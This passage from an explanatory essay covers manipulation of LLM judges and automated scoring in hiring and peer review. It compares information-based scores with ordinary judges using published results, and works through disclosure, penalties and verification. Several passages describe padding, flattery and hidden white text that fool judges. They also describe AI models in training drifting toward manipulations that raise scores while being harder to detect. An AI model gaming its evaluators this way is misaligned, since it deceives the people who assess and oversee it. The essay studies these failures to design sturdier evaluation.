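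Their model also assumes that a developer can raise its score only by getting better at the tested tasks. Private tasks discourage narrow preparation, but they don't protect the judge from a text that manipulates it whatever the question, like the one Zheng and colleagues wrote for their null model.

### Should applicants know the criteria?

Ruth can't choose the right course unless she knows that the employer wants pension knowledge. She also can't challenge a mistake under a rule she has never seen. European law gives people in her position some support. Björkegren and colleagues cite Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. That phrase could cover anything from naming the criteria to publishing their exact weights.

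Technology companies often say that disclosure would make their decisions worse. The Kenyan results partly support this, but they also show that a company can reduce the damage by designing the rule to be disclosed. A company could estimate the damage in advance by measuring manipulation costs without revealing the rule. In Kenya, the researchers predicted that disclosure would raise the error by at most 4% across the three targets, but by their own comparison it rose by 8%.

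Secrecy is also unlikely to be equal, since applicants with friends in recruitment may learn the criteria anyway.

Schools have long compromised by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An employer could likewise announce that it wants three years of payroll work and knowledge of pension rules without revealing the questions it will ask. If a language model is the judge, the employer has a stronger case for keeping the exact prompt private, because applicants need the criteria to improve, while the prompt is mainly useful to someone refining a text to manipulate the judge.

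### Scoring what two accounts have in common

Sometimes a judge has a second text on the same subject by someone other than the person being scored, such as another reviewer's report on the same paper. An ordinary judge uses this second text to decide how good the submission is. Some researchers instead measure the *mutual information* between the two texts, which is how much knowing one helps predict the other. Praise that would fit any paper doesn't help predict what another reviewer wrote, so it should not raise the score.

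For two reviewers who only vote to accept or reject, one version of the measure is

I = ½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)|

Here p(x, y) is how often the first reviewer votes x while the second votes y, and p(x)p(y) is how often that would happen if their votes were unrelated. The sum covers all four combinations of votes. Suppose the votes are as follows.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
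|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First reviewer rejects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Unrelated votes would put 0.25 in each cell. Each cell differs from that by 0.15, so the four differences add up to 0.6, and I is half of that, or 0.3. Suppose the first reviewer wants to please and turns half of her rejections, chosen at random, into acceptances. Her score falls to 0.15. If she accepts everything, it falls to zero.

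This illustrates the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that changing a text can't raise its mutual information with the reference unless the writer has new information about the subject. Padding, flattery and a more confident tone therefore can't raise the true value. But the theorem doesn't guard against a reviewer who reverses every vote. I stays at 0.3 in that case, because a reviewer who is reliably wrong provides as much information as one who is reliably right.

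Nobody can calculate these probabilities for whole texts, so researchers have a language model estimate them. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses the model to judge whether two texts come from the same source, testing it on pairs that do and pairs that don't. The score is higher the better the model separates the two kinds of pair. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the reference into separate statements. A model checks whether the submission supports each one, and the method subtracts the submission's support for statements from an unrelated reference. Errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. If the estimates are off by at most ε on average, a manipulation can still raise the expected score by up to 2ε.

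### Do information scores work better than judges?

Robertson and Koyejo prompted about 30 versions of a writer for each of ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews. Some versions did the task faithfully, while others were lazy or deliberately misleading. GPT-4o mini either estimated shared information or acted as an ordinary judge with access to the source.

The researchers tested whether a pair of faithful texts would score higher than a pair with one bad text. Guessing would be right half the time. On the nine collections of translations and summaries, the information score was right 70% to 77% of the time, and the judge 54% to 68%. On peer reviews, the information score was right only 54% of the time, and the judge 49%.

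Robertson and Koyejo also tried four simple alterations, such as padding, on summaries of Reddit posts. The judge started at only 54%, so its fall to chance (51% to 54%), which they emphasise, was small. The information score fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, still much better than the judge. But none of the alterations raised the judge's average score, while all four slightly raised the average information score, which is awkward for the theory.

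In August 2026 Xu and colleagues published a larger comparison using seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They rewrote texts without adding content, for example by rephrasing them, adding empty sentences or making every claim more extreme. They also removed content in various ways to see whether the score would fall. In the table, a manipulation counts as successful if the score rose by a statistically significant amount, and a loss of content counts as missed if the score did not fall significantly. The last column gives the range of correlations across the four collections that have human ratings.

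| Scoring method | Successful manipulations, of 30 | Missed losses of content, of 37 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 26 | 10 | 0.21 to 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 | 5 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 19 | 5 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 18 | 4 | 0.30 to 0.62 |
| Information score, whole texts | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
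| Information score, statements | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

Both information scores passed every manipulation test, but a noisy score can also pass easily because noise hides small rises. Noise may explain much of the result for whole texts, where the score also missed 15 losses of content, but it doesn't explain the result for statements, where the score detected nearly all of them. The whole-text version also failed to penalise reversed verdicts on two collections of peer reviews, which fits the gap in the theorem.

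The ordinary judges could be badly misled. On one set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the original answers more than one standard deviation below answers that a model had written from only weak context. But the ordinary judges generally agreed with human ratings better than the new method did, often by a wide margin, so Xu and colleagues are generous in calling their method competitive in this respect. They also used a fixed list of manipulations, whereas a model in training would keep searching for whatever raises its score. They recommend testing against such a search.

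A more basic problem in hiring is that there is no independent text to compare with the resume. A letter from Ruth's former manager might serve. Her resume would then score well if it agreed with the letter about the payroll for 60 people, but this would show that the resume was true, not that she suited the job. The theorem also assumes that the two texts are linked only by their subject. If Ruth drafts the letter for her manager to sign, or two students ask the same chatbot for an essay, the texts will agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

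### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a false claim is worth g to an applicant if nobody discovers it. The employer discovers it with probability d, and the applicant then gains nothing from the claim and also pays a penalty L. On average, the claim brings her

(1 − d)g − dL

This is zero or less if

L ≥ g(1 − d)/d

If the employer discovers half of all false claims, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain to deter them. If the employer discovers 90%, the penalty can be a ninth of the gain, but at 7% it has to be about 13 times the gain. For a job worth $20,000 to Martin, that penalty would be about $266,000.

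Employers have nothing like that. They can reject Martin, but he expected to be rejected, so he loses almost nothing. They can also refuse his future applications, which Cohen and colleagues mention as a reason for applicants not to invent facts. ICML threatens a larger penalty, rejecting the co-authors' other papers, which gives them a reason to check the file.

The formula treats d as fixed, but subjects can switch to a manipulation that is harder to find. A modest penalty can deter hidden text if software usually finds it, but an applicant who fears the penalty may move her false skills from white text into a visible job description. AI models can do something similar without planning it, as Google's accidental training run showed.

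Large penalties also do more harm when the employer accuses an honest person, so raising the chance of discovery is safer than raising the penalty.

### Checking the claims that matter

An employer with 500 applicants can't call everyone's previous employers, but it can call those of the five finalists, whose lies could otherwise get them the job. If the calls expose 90% of the finalists' lies, a penalty worth about $2,200 is enough to remove the incentive to lie for a $20,000 job. Several wasted interviews and a ban on future applications might come close to that amount.

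Martin may still have taken an honest applicant's place among the finalists. The employer can limit the harm by moving to the next applicant in the ranking whenever a finalist fails the check. If half the people near the top have lied, it will have to check about ten to find five honest ones. It could also check a few randomly chosen applicants from the whole pool to see how common lying is and whether it is more common on the shortlist.

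Some skills are easier to test than to verify by phone. The employer could give the finalists a month of payroll records containing a pension error and have them find and correct it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory supports this kind of second measure. The test has to be supervised, since a chatbot could do a take-home version for Martin as easily as it wrote his letter. It also takes each person an hour or two, which is reasonable to ask of five finalists but not of 500 applicants, most of whom have no chance of getting the job.
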